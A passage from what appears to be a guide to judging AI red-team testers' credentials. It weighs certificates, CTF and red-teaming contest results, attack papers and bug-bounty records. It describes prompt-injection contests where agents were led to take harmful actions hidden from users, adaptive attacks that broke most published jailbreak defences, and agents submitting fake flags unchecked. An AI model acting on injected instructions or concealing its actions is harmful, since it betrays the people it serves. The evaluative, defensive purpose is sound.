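TCM Security, a smaller issuer of practical certificates, takes a middle position. Under the policy in its *AI Tools and Certification Exams*, candidates may use AI if they explain in their report where, why and how they used it, and if the work still shows their own understanding. The explanation could be quite informative for an examiner who reads it carefully, but it depends on candidates being honest.

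There is a reasonable case for the OSAI rule allowing AI tools in the exam. Testers will have these tools at work, so an exam that forbids them measures something buyers don't need. Harder targets can also offset the help candidates get from AI, as in Spence's signaling model, unless AI mainly helps weak candidates. In that case, the exam would mostly measure the chatbot, which the buyer could use without hiring the tester.

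The OSAI exam will also get easier as models improve, unless the company keeps making it harder. A pass from July 2028 could show less skill than one from July 2026, even if the syllabus and pass mark stay the same. The OSCP+ should hold its value better if proctors can enforce the ban.

### Does ordinary security skill transfer to AI?

The companies that sell these certificates give answers that suit their products. OffSec tells OSCP holders they already have most of the right habits: mapping a system before attacking it, moving from one compromised part to the next, and persisting when nothing works. It estimates they need 50 to 100 hours of study to reach the OSAI. EC-Council says penetration testers don't know how to exploit language models or AI agents. Both companies could be right, since a person can have useful habits and still lack important knowledge.

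Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. They draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported planning the engagement with the client, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software.

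These counts show how separate the two research communities are, but not how well a member of one would do the other's work, because nobody in the review gave both groups the same system to test. Published papers may also be a poor guide to what commercial testers do.

Sinha and colleagues' main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that a chatbot or an AI agent is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination, and a tester who looks only at the model or only at the software will miss those flaws. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, so Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI as well, with help from people who know models.

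Others argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from software and need separate bug bounties and disclosure centres. They think treating AI testing as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reject this view, but their paper contains some of the best evidence for it. Conventional vulnerabilities usually come from isolated mistakes that a small code change can fix. Models fail in ways people don't predict, for reasons that are hard to trace, and many of their known weaknesses have no fix. Someone used to looking for a particular faulty setting may not be good at exploring a model's behaviour across thousands of conversations.

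How far security skills transfer to AI testing probably depends on the target. For an agent that can read email and run code, much of the risk lies in permissions and connections between programs, so a good penetration tester with a few months of AI experience should be useful. Network skills are much less useful for testing a model that a developer is about to release with little software around it. Security testers also need other people to judge harm. Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult chemists or virologists when the risk is AI-assisted weapon development.

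### How much weight to give a certificate

The OSAI exam had been open for less than three months by early October 2026, so there had been little time to compare OSAI holders' results with other testers'. OffSec's exam guide doesn't list a pass rate. A low one would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Leaked exam answers would make a certificate weaker evidence of skill, because unskilled candidates could buy or borrow the answers and pass. OffSec forbids candidates from recording their screens for this reason. Buyers could ask issuers how often they replace the exam machines and whether they have ever withdrawn certificates after a leak.

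Holding a very new certificate, such as the OSAI, can be good evidence of a tester's skill, but lacking it is almost no evidence against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of skilled testers and 0.5% of unskilled ones hold the OSAI. Skilled testers are then eight times as likely to hold it, so having it raises a tester's chance of being skilled from the earlier 30% to 77%. Not having it lowers that chance only to 29%. A buyer who insisted on the OSAI would turn away 96% of skilled testers.

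The OSCP+ and OSAI+ overlap as signals because they come from the same company, use a similar format and reward persistence over a long day of hacking. But the OSAI+ adds direct evidence of work on AI components. If a tester already holds both, the buyer would probably learn more from a short practical trial on a system like their own than from a third certificate.

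## What do competition results show?

Buyers will see two kinds of contest results on testers' CVs. In a hacking contest, usually a capture the flag (CTF), players earn points by breaking into deliberately weak systems and recovering hidden strings called flags. In an AI red-teaming contest, players try to make AI models misbehave. Online CTF rankings are now much weaker evidence of a person's own skill because of AI tools. Placings in AI red-teaming contests are more relevant to the job, but they depend heavily on how many attempts a player makes.

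### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, an online CTF for students and other learners. The 2026 contest lasted ten days and drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the previous five contests, concentrating on the teams ranked 6 to 50, which are strong but not the very best.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Leading teams that finished within 24 hours |
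|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

Some of these years aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers used a larger set of challenges in 2022 and cut the contest from 14 days to 10 in 2025. Neither change explains why all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge in 2026. The organisers had to rank those teams by finishing time, so the team that came 10th was faster than the team that came 45th, but the ranking contains no other evidence that its players are better.

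Weaker players improved too. The solve rate for hard challenges across the whole field rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge also dropped, from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This figure reflects only the fastest team on each challenge, so a few very fast teams could account for the drop. The 100% solve rate is better evidence that the change affected dozens of teams.

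Kearns and colleagues conclude that AI assistance is the most plausible main cause, but they inferred this from the results, without a record of the tools players used on their own computers. They also considered easier challenges, leaked answers, and stronger players as explanations. They say the difficulty stayed the same, and that leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams instead of immediate solves by the top teams.

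Kearns and colleagues are less convincing when they argue against stronger players as an explanation. Among returning competitors, 84% of those who came back before AI tools were widely available improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who came back after 2023. They say that a more talented field would have improved across the board. But a percentile compares a player with everyone else, so an influx of talented newcomers would also have lowered returning players' percentiles.

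AI is still the most likely explanation, since it is hard to see what else could have brought 50 teams to a perfect score in a single year. There is also more direct evidence that some players used AI agents. In the 2026 logs, wrong flags arrived faster than a person could plausibly submit them, and the organisers disqualified some of the players responsible.

Some of these players wrote to the organisers to complain. Their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. The players said they hadn't meant to cheat, and some asked the university to get the fake flags taken down.

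A false flag does little damage in a CTF because the scoring system rejects it. Commercial engagements have no such system, so a tester who relies on an agent without checking its work could send the buyer a convincing report of flaws that don't exist and leave the buyer's engineers to discover the mistake. A high CTF placing is therefore weak evidence that a tester checks an agent's work.

### Humans against AI teams

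Hack The Box, a security training company, has a more direct record of AI use because some teams in its contests register accounts for their agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers its 2026 contest for companies' security teams. Agent accounts appeared on 33 of the top 100 teams. They appeared on 17 of the top 25 (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%).

The company warns that this doesn't show agents caused the high placings. Strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, but this probably understates how much AI helped teams, because a player could paste a challenge into a chatbot and submit the answer from an ordinary account.

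This contest still separates its leading teams better than picoCTF does. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from two in 2024 and three in 2025. The challenges changed each year, so AI and skill may not explain all of that rise.

In November 2025, Hack The Box compared humans and AI more directly at its NeuroGrid contest, where human-only teams and human-supervised AI teams attempted the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the best human team finished all 36 and the best AI team finished 32. Help Net Security covered the result in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

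The typical AI team did better than the typical human team. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' across the whole field, and 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. The larger figure is partly due to the company's method, which was to calculate the ratio for each challenge and then average the ratios.

Suppose 60% of AI teams and 30% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 6% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios of AI to human solve rates are 2 and 6, which average 4, even though the AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges in total. For teams that completed at least one challenge, Hack The Box also gives overall solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

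The human team's four-challenge lead also needs caution. Teams chose which contest to enter, and 958 human teams attempted at least one challenge, compared with 120 AI teams. The best of 958 will tend to beat the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally good. Hack The Box's briefing doesn't describe any check that the human-only teams worked without AI. The AI models are also almost a year old, so the lead may have disappeared.

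### How an AI tool won NeuroGrid

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their AI hacking tool, CAI, won NeuroGrid with 41 of 45 flags. This seems to conflict with results in which a human team finished every challenge and the best AI team finished only 32 of 36.

*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the competitor who came fifth among the AI teams, explains that the 45 flags were spread over 36 challenges, some with several flags, and that humans competed in a separate contest. CAI therefore came first among about 155 AI teams without competing against the best humans.

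CAI missed four flags, and Hack The Box's best AI team left four challenges unfinished. These are probably the same result if each missing flag belonged to a different challenge, although Hack The Box doesn't name the team. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, and 0ca notes that the top human team solved all three.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has made this kind of CTF a "solved game". Their results in contests against humans are more mixed. In a 48-hour contest on industrial systems, CAI briefly led after seven hours, but its developers stopped it at 24 hours and it finished sixth. In another, with 8,129 teams, it ranked 22nd when they stopped it after three hours, and it finished 859th.

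These runs show that an AI agent could reach the top of an online leaderboard within hours in 2025. Early leads and peak ranks are therefore poor evidence of a human player's skill. The runs don't show where CAI would have finished if it had continued.

Both companies draw conclusions that suit their business. The developers of an AI hacking tool say AI has beaten the contests, while a company that trains people says human expertise has become more valuable.

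0ca's account is more useful to a buyer because it describes what the competitor did. 0ca says the agents did all the solving, while the human started them, noticed when they gave up and encouraged them to try something else. A free model solved eight challenges. 0ca then paid for better models, which solved more, and says a lack of money and time limited the result.

0ca could honestly list fifth place in the NeuroGrid CTF on a CV. The result is good evidence that 0ca can build and run automated attacks, which some vendors sell, but weak evidence that 0ca can find the same flaws by hand. Most of the transcripts are public, so a buyer could read them to see how much the human contributed, though few competitors are this open.

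### Contests in breaking AI models

Gray Swan sells testing by the top performers in its Arena contests, so it has an interest in showing that these contests find talent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. In one scenario, players had to make an AI medical assistant reveal another patient's records.

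Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later contest in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants attacked AI agents by prompt injection, for example through an email or a web page. An attack generally counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest.

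In the later contest, the top 50 users, 11% of the participants, produced about 88% of the successful attacks. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for the other 414. Taking part in such a contest is therefore almost no evidence of skill, but a high placing sets a person well apart from most of the field.

Dziemian and colleagues say this pattern suggests that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, but persistence could explain much of the ranking. The top 50 users also made about 88% of the attempts, averaging about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for the others. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, they and the other users both succeeded on about 3% of their attempts. The number of successes against each model also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

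Skill may still have played a large part. The leaders may have spent more time on difficult models, which would lower their success rate. People who keep failing also tend to give up, so making thousands of attempts may partly be a result of early success. And persistence is worth paying for, because a tester who stops after 80 attempts could easily miss a failure that appears once in a thousand. But a buyer can't assume from these results that a highly placed player needs fewer attempts than anyone else to break a system. A tester with only a day to test the cleaning-products company's chatbot needs to be efficient as well as persistent.

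A player's total depends heavily on which model they attack. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, 20 successes would take about 235 attempts on the first model and 4,000 on the second.

Attacks that beat the stronger model also worked more widely. The researchers took a sample of successful attacks and tried them on other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A few successes against the hardest model in a contest are therefore better evidence of skill than many successes against the easiest.

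HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a smaller contest in September 2025, with 11 tasks over ten days. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report that about 98% of active entrants solved the first task and about 34% solved the last. The first figure is inflated because "active" meant having solved at least one task, which only 217 of the 504 registrants did. Since nearly all of those 217 solved the first task, solving it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 among them.

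The last task was more informative. Entrants had to get private performance reviews out of a system meant to restrict access to them, which took several steps. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved this one, so the other 51 had solved every task except this one. A buyer would learn more from asking whether someone solved the last task than from asking how many tasks they solved, since 10 and 11 look almost the same on a CV.

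### What a rank rewards

Contests reward different things, and many reward several at once. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had a $171,800 prize pool, with prizes for the total number of successes, for reaching certain thresholds, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Two prizewinners could therefore have done quite different things.

Prizes for volume favour players who reuse an attack. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single user. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks that reused one template with only small changes of wording, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

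The attacks in the fifth group came from nine users. They may have known the same published technique, or some may have copied others. The researchers removed exact duplicates on the same model and scenario from their figures, but a copy with a few words changed would still count. Someone who borrowed an attack could therefore finish with a total similar to its inventor's. A buyer could ask how many distinct attacks a player devised.

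Automation also raises volume. The leading players averaged about 340 different attempts a day over the two main weeks of the later Gray Swan contest. A person could reach the same total by making small edits to the same text or by having a language model write the variations.

Speed depends on when people are free as well as how good they are. In the HackerOne contest, the median entrant's first success came 13.6 hours after the contest opened, but only about 19 minutes after that entrant first launched a task. A prize for the first break similarly favours people who are awake when the organisers release a new target, and agents, which can start at any hour. In an earlier Hack The Box contest, CAI was the first to solve one challenge, four minutes ahead of a human team.

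Luck also affects competition results. The Gray Swan contest judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Buyers need findings that engineers can reproduce, but a player who made thousands of attempts will have had some successes that nobody could reliably repeat.

Rankings based on successes also don't account for mistakes. Players in the later Gray Swan contest could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and about 13% passed. They may have had little to lose by submitting a doubtful attack, so the low pass rate doesn't prove that they were bad at judging their own work. But a tester who was wrong about seven in eight findings would waste a great deal of the buyer's time, so it would be useful for buyers to ask what share of a player's submissions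 passed.

All of these contests leave out the parts of the job that most need subject knowledge. The organisers choose the threat, tell players exactly what counts as success and arrange the judging. A player could win by getting the cleaning-products chatbot to give the cupboard answer, even if they hadn't thought of the cupboard themselves or known that the answer was dangerous. A high rank is evidence of skill at getting past safeguards, and perhaps of patience in elicitation, but not of skill at judging harm.

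### What to ask about a placing

An online CTF result from before 2023 is fairly good evidence that the players did the work themselves, while AI agents could have done most of the work behind one from 2026. Results from 2025 are hard to interpret. Teams at picoCTF still had normal-looking scores that year, but Kearns and colleagues note that five of the eight AI teams in a Hack The Box contest that April solved 19 of 20 challenges. In AI red teaming contests, by contrast, a recent result is usually better evidence, because skills in attacking models go out of date.

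A buyer should also ask whether the rules allowed AI and how the organisers enforced them. An unenforceable ban makes a ranking less informative, because honest players lose places to those who secretly use AI. Kearns and colleagues doubt that organisers can keep AI out of large online contests. A contest that allows AI avoids this problem, but the buyer then needs to know what the person contributed.

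Many CTF results belong to teams. The average picoCTF team in 2026 had about five members, and all of them can list the placing, even if the team did very well because of one excellent player. The buyer should ask which challenges the tester solved, and whether the scoreboard or the other members can confirm it. The buyer should ask the same when a vendor advertises a team's win.

Live events are better evidence than online ones if the organisers or other players can see what each person is doing. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparisons to move to classrooms, clubs and local events for this reason. Winning a small supervised contest could show more about someone's own skill than placing in a much better-known, anonymous global one, although the smaller contest may have weaker competitors.

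Some researchers recommend attack-and-defence contests, in which teams protect their own systems while attacking others'. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these contests test adaptation in ways that standalone puzzles don't. This is plausible because the opponents respond, but CAI's five contests all used standalone puzzles, so they don't test the claim.

The competition tasks should match the work the tester will do. For testing serious cyber risk, challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws are directly relevant, although the organisers plant these flaws. Bug-bounty rankings are based on flaws that were not planted. For testing a customer-service chatbot, a good result in an AI red-teaming contest is more relevant than a better result in a cryptography contest.

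Results on individual challenges can be more informative than the overall rank. Of the three NeuroGrid challenges that no AI team solved, two involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs and the third concerned blockchains. A person who solved one of those in November 2025 probably did something that the available agents couldn't. The buyer could ask that person to explain the solution in a short call, including any failed attempts. Someone who only supervised an agent would find this difficult unless they had studied its work closely.

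## What do published attacks and credited vulnerabilities show?

Testers can also point to flaws they found in real products, or to papers in which they broke someone else's defence. These findings are often closer to the job than contest results, because nobody planted a flaw for the tester to find. Their value as evidence depends on who else has checked them. AI tools have made even well-checked findings weaker evidence of a person's own skill.

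### Who checked the finding?

An advisory is a notice in which a product's maker describes a security flaw and usually credits the finder. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue is a numbered list of publicly known software flaws. The table lists these records from the most outside checking to the least.

| Record | Who checks it | What the check establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
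| Advisory from the affected company | The company's engineers, on their own system | The flaw was real and this person or team reported it | How they found it |
| Peer-reviewed attack paper | Independent researchers, mostly by reading | The method is clear and the results are plausible | Whether the results repeat, and who did what |
| CVE entry | The organisation that issues the number, sometimes the product's maker | The flaw has a public description | How serious it is, and sometimes whether the maker agrees |
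| Bug-bounty ranking | Companies check the reports, and the platform adds up the points | The account has filed many valid reports | Whether they were hard to find |
| Vendor blog post | The vendor's own staff | The vendor will make the claim in public | Nearly everything else |
| Screenshot on social media | Nobody | Nothing | Whether it is genuine |

The order of the top two is debatable. An affected company can reproduce the flaw on its own system and has good reason to doubt a false claim. Reviewers usually work from the text of a paper, and they make mistakes. In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described how a top security conference had accepted a defence paper with "impossible claims". He could break the defence by changing one line of code, and could still do so after its designers tried to fix it. Attack papers are easier to check than defence papers, because anyone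 with the code and the target can run the attack.

A preprint, which researchers post online before peer review, is much weaker evidence of expertise than a paper that has passed it. An automatically compiled list at Waseda University contains 2,806 preprints from the year to September 2026 on attacks on machine learning and defences against them, so having written one does little to distinguish a tester.

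CVE numbers mostly cover software flaws, so a good jailbreaker may have no CVE credits. A tester might earn one for breaking into the cleaning-products company's chatbot through a faulty plug-in, but probably not for using prompts to get past its safety training.

### A strong attack paper

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

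The researchers used four kinds of attacker that adapted to each defence: an algorithm that works from the model's internal calculations, a language model that learns from trial and error, an automated search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions to the model, standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

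The people came from an online contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The search did better than the other two.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the search, which had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while the crowd had many people working separately. The entrants also spread their effort unevenly. Still, the crowd together broke every scenario and its best all-round member missed about a quarter of them, which is relevant to a buyer who hires a contest's top entrant.

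Several features make the paper by Nasr and colleagues credible. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand and report a case where their automated attacker earned a high score without really beating the defence. One of the researchers, Sander Schulhoff, had himself written up one of the defences they broke. The paper has since passed peer review at USENIX Security, a major security conference.

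The paper's evidence about each author depends on what that person did, which its contribution list describes in unusual detail. Milad Nasr built the trial-and-error attack and Chawin Sitawarin built the automated search. Carlini built the attack that uses internal calculations, which the team tried on only one of the 12 defences. Schulhoff and Michael Ilie organised the contest. Nasr, Sitawarin and Carlini have therefore shown that they can design automated attacks on defended systems, and Schulhoff and Ilie have shown that they can run a large human test.

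The contest is no evidence that any author is good at breaking models by hand, because the entrants wrote the attacks. The same is true of Dziemian and colleagues, who organised, sponsored or analysed a Gray Swan contest whose entrants supplied the attacks.

### A jailbreak announcement without a method

Suppose a vendor announces on its blog that its team jailbroke a new model within an hour of release. The post includes one alarming answer but no method, no count of attempts and no repeat runs.

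A buyer can't distinguish a reliable attack from a lucky one without knowing the number of attempts, even if the team that published it is excellent. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts on average, anyone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a script can do that in an hour. Nobody can repeat the attack without also knowing the model's version and settings.

Nasr and colleagues reported success rates, the number of queries, the models' names and the scoring rule, all of which this post omits. A vendor may have good reasons to withhold the attack itself, but it could publish these details without helping an attacker. If it won't share them even in private, the announcement provides almost no evidence of skill.

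### XBOW at the top of the ranking

The start-up XBOW sells an automated penetration tester of the same name. In June 2025, the company announced in *The Road to Top 1* that the tester had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. Waisman (2025) then claimed in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the tester ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

The US placing isn't in dispute. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reported it too, with comments from HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins. The company's description of what lay behind it is less reliable. According to XBOW, the owners of the bounty programmes confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The same post breaks down the nearly 1,060 submissions as follows:

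| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" (usually no fix needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The companies had therefore accepted about 41% of the submissions. Many of the duplicates were probably real flaws that somebody else had reported first, but the claim that owners confirmed every submission can't be right. Readers can correct it only because XBOW published the figures. More than 400 accepted reports is still a remarkable total.

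Programme owners graded 885 of the flaws over 90 days and rated two-thirds of them medium or low severity. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He thought AI would struggle to find loopholes that depend on what an application is for. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, denied that its findings were basic.

XBOW also says its system needs no human input. But its staff helped work out which targets were in scope, built a scoring system to choose among them, and reviewed each finding before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. De Moor said engineers make adjustments when a task takes more than 100 attempts. The company reached first place with funding, security researchers, AI researchers and a lot of computing power. If one of its employees later joined a red-teaming vendor, the ranking would be weak evidence of what that person could do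 alone.

HackerOne responded by splitting its ranking, a change its news page dates to 5 August 2025. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* explains that individuals and "AI-powered collectives" now appear separately, and that two other measures remain central: Signal, which reflects how often someone's reports are valid, and Impact, which reflects how severe the flaws are. A buyer would do better to ask a tester for these two figures than for a rank, because submitting many reports inflates them less.

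The split is between companies and individuals, so it doesn't distinguish AI's work from people's, as Prins conceded when he said that lots of hackers have AI in their toolkit. HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents in 2025, but a person who reports a flaw that an agent found would presumably still count as an individual.

A CVE credit may also reflect a machine's work. XBOW's automated system found CVE-2025-49493, a flaw in a testing product from the internet company Akamai. A buyer who saw a person's name beside a similar entry couldn't tell from the number whether that person or a machine had found the flaw.

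### Machine-written reports in 2026

The free data-transfer program curl has one of the best-documented records of how AI has affected vulnerability reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025, as the volume doubled, the figure fell below 5%. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

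Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April almost all reports involved AI, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. In a poll he calls unscientific, maintainers of more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend.

Google seems to have had the opposite experience. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through that programme on 1 October because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already tightened its conditions earlier in the year by asking for proof of reproduction or a fix that the project had accepted, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*.

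The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Even in curl's better period, about five in six reports did not describe a vulnerability, though more of them than before identified an ordinary bug. Money may explain some of the remaining difference, since curl had stopped paying for reports and Google had not. Either way, the number of reports a tester has submitted is almost no evidence of skill, so a buyer should ask how many the recipients confirmed.

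Confirmed reports have also become weaker evidence of skill, in their case because an unskilled person with a good tool can now find real flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of skilled testers and 3% of unskilled ones once had credit for a confirmed vulnerability, a likelihood ratio of 10. If 30% of available testers are skilled, a tester with a credit would have had an 81% chance of being skilled. If AI tools raise the shares with a credit to 40% and 20%, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to 46%, even though every flaw is genuine.

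Nobody seems to have measured the real shares, but the number of flaws being found has grown. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update for March 2026 and 966 in September's. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security list because different people find the same things with the same tools. Credit for such a flaw may go to whoever ran the tool first.

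The public record rarely shows how much a reporter relied on AI. People who report flaws to curl seldom name their tools. Stenberg added a form that required them to declare AI use, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. GitHub now asks for a working demonstration of every flaw, which should filter out imaginary ones but doesn't show how much of the reasoning was the reporter's own.

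AI assistance is no reason to dismiss a finding. Torvalds asks reporters to read the documentation, write a fix and add something to what the AI produced, which suggests what to look for in a credited flaw. One that came with a correct explanation and a good fix is better evidence of expertise than a credit alone, though AI can help with those too.

Automation may also make attack papers a weaker signal of expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published defences unaided, a task that machine-learning security experts regularly do. In the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, a language model already wrote the attacks. The researchers' skill lay in designing the search and checking its results, which is harder to automate but also harder to see from an abstract.

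### Good testers with nothing to show

Commercial testers usually work under confidentiality agreements, so someone who has spent five years attacking unreleased models may have no publications. Other good work stays out of the public record by accident. HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, relaying the Financial Times, describes how Apple limited the number of reports each researcher could have open at once. The limit blocked the start-up Bynario from reporting a serious flaw it had found with AI help, although Apple later got in touch.

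Experienced people may also leave public programmes. Shubham Shah, a security researcher with a decade of bounty reports, told Help Net Security that he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that fail to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. If others like him move to private work, the public rankings will omit some of the best people, and having few recent public reports will be even weaker evidence against a tester.

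Published findings also go out of date. Nasr and colleagues attacked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since released newer ones. The method of adapting to a defence should still be useful, but a particular jailbreak may not work on any model a buyer runs. A tester whose best result is a single attack on a retired model has shown less skill than one who has successfully attacked several generations of models.

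### How to read a tester's record

A buyer can get through most of a record in an hour by taking these steps in order.

1. **Find the name.** Look for the assigned tester in the author list, advisory or CVE credit. If only the vendor's name appears, treat the finding as the firm's, and ask who did the work.
2. **Separate the contributions.** Read the contributions statement if there is one. Otherwise ask the tester which part was theirs and, if the finding matters to the decision, ask a co-author too.
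3. **Check the target and date.** Note which model or product the tester attacked, whether anyone still uses it and how closely it resembles the buyer's system.
4. **Look for the denominator.** Find the number of attempts behind the successes, or the number of submissions behind the confirmed reports. XBOW's 433 accepted reports look different beside the 1,060 it submitted.
5. **Ask about the method in a live conversation.** Stenberg noticed that some reporters pasted his follow-up questions into a chatbot and sent back its overlong answers. This is harder to do on a call. Good questions include what failed first and why the flaw existed.
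6. **Look for independent replication.** The best evidence is that someone with no stake in the result repeated it. This isn't always possible. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but only 95 successful attacks, none of which worked on a closed model, and gave the full set to two government institutes. Where nobody has published a replication, the buyer can ask the tester to reproduce one finding, several times, on a system the buyer controls.

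## Which qualifications count for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber testing?

A record of successful attacks shows that a tester can break into systems or get past a model's safeguards, but rarely whether they can tell if an answer about a pathogen or a power station would help an attacker. To judge that ability, buyers in high-severity domains look at degrees, laboratory work, operational experience and security clearances. Regulators have begun to specify what they expect, mostly for teams and firms rather than individual testers.

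### The EU's list of qualifications

The most explicit official list is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three kinds of qualification:

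- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published method of evaluating models for that risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from a closely related field

The Commission calls these qualifications "indicative", so they are examples rather than entry requirements, and having one does not guarantee that a tester is suitable. Relevance to the risk matters most. A doctorate in virology is useful for judging pandemic risk, but one in plant ecology is not much use, even though both are biology doctorates. Who qualifies also depends a good deal on how generously a developer interprets "equivalent" experience.

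Having designed an evaluation method shows that a tester can build a test, which is a different skill from questioning a model by hand or judging its answers. The three-year threshold is modest, which fits Van Iddekinge and colleagues' finding that longer experience barely predicts performance.

The requirement applies to the team as a whole, so a jailbreaker with three years in AI security and a virologist with a doctorate could satisfy it together. A vendor could truthfully say its team meets Appendix 3.4 even if the jailbreaker graded all the virology answers, so a buyer should ask which member holds which qualification.

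Under the same appendix, developers must give the team enough time and access. The Commission suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. It also wants teams to have, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Because that version seldom refuses, the team needs much less skill at jailbreaking, and the results depend more on elicitation and harm judgement. An excellent team with three days and a heavily guarded model could easily learn less than an average team with a month and an unguarded one.

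Few buyers have to follow any of this, and the cleaning-products company wouldn't have to. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Other buyers may still come across the list. CSET suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of developers worldwide. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template safety framework with a section on qualified evaluation teams. Vendors may start to describe their staff in the list's terms, and a buyer can base questions on the list even where it has no legal force.

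### Outside evaluators, and what happens if there are none

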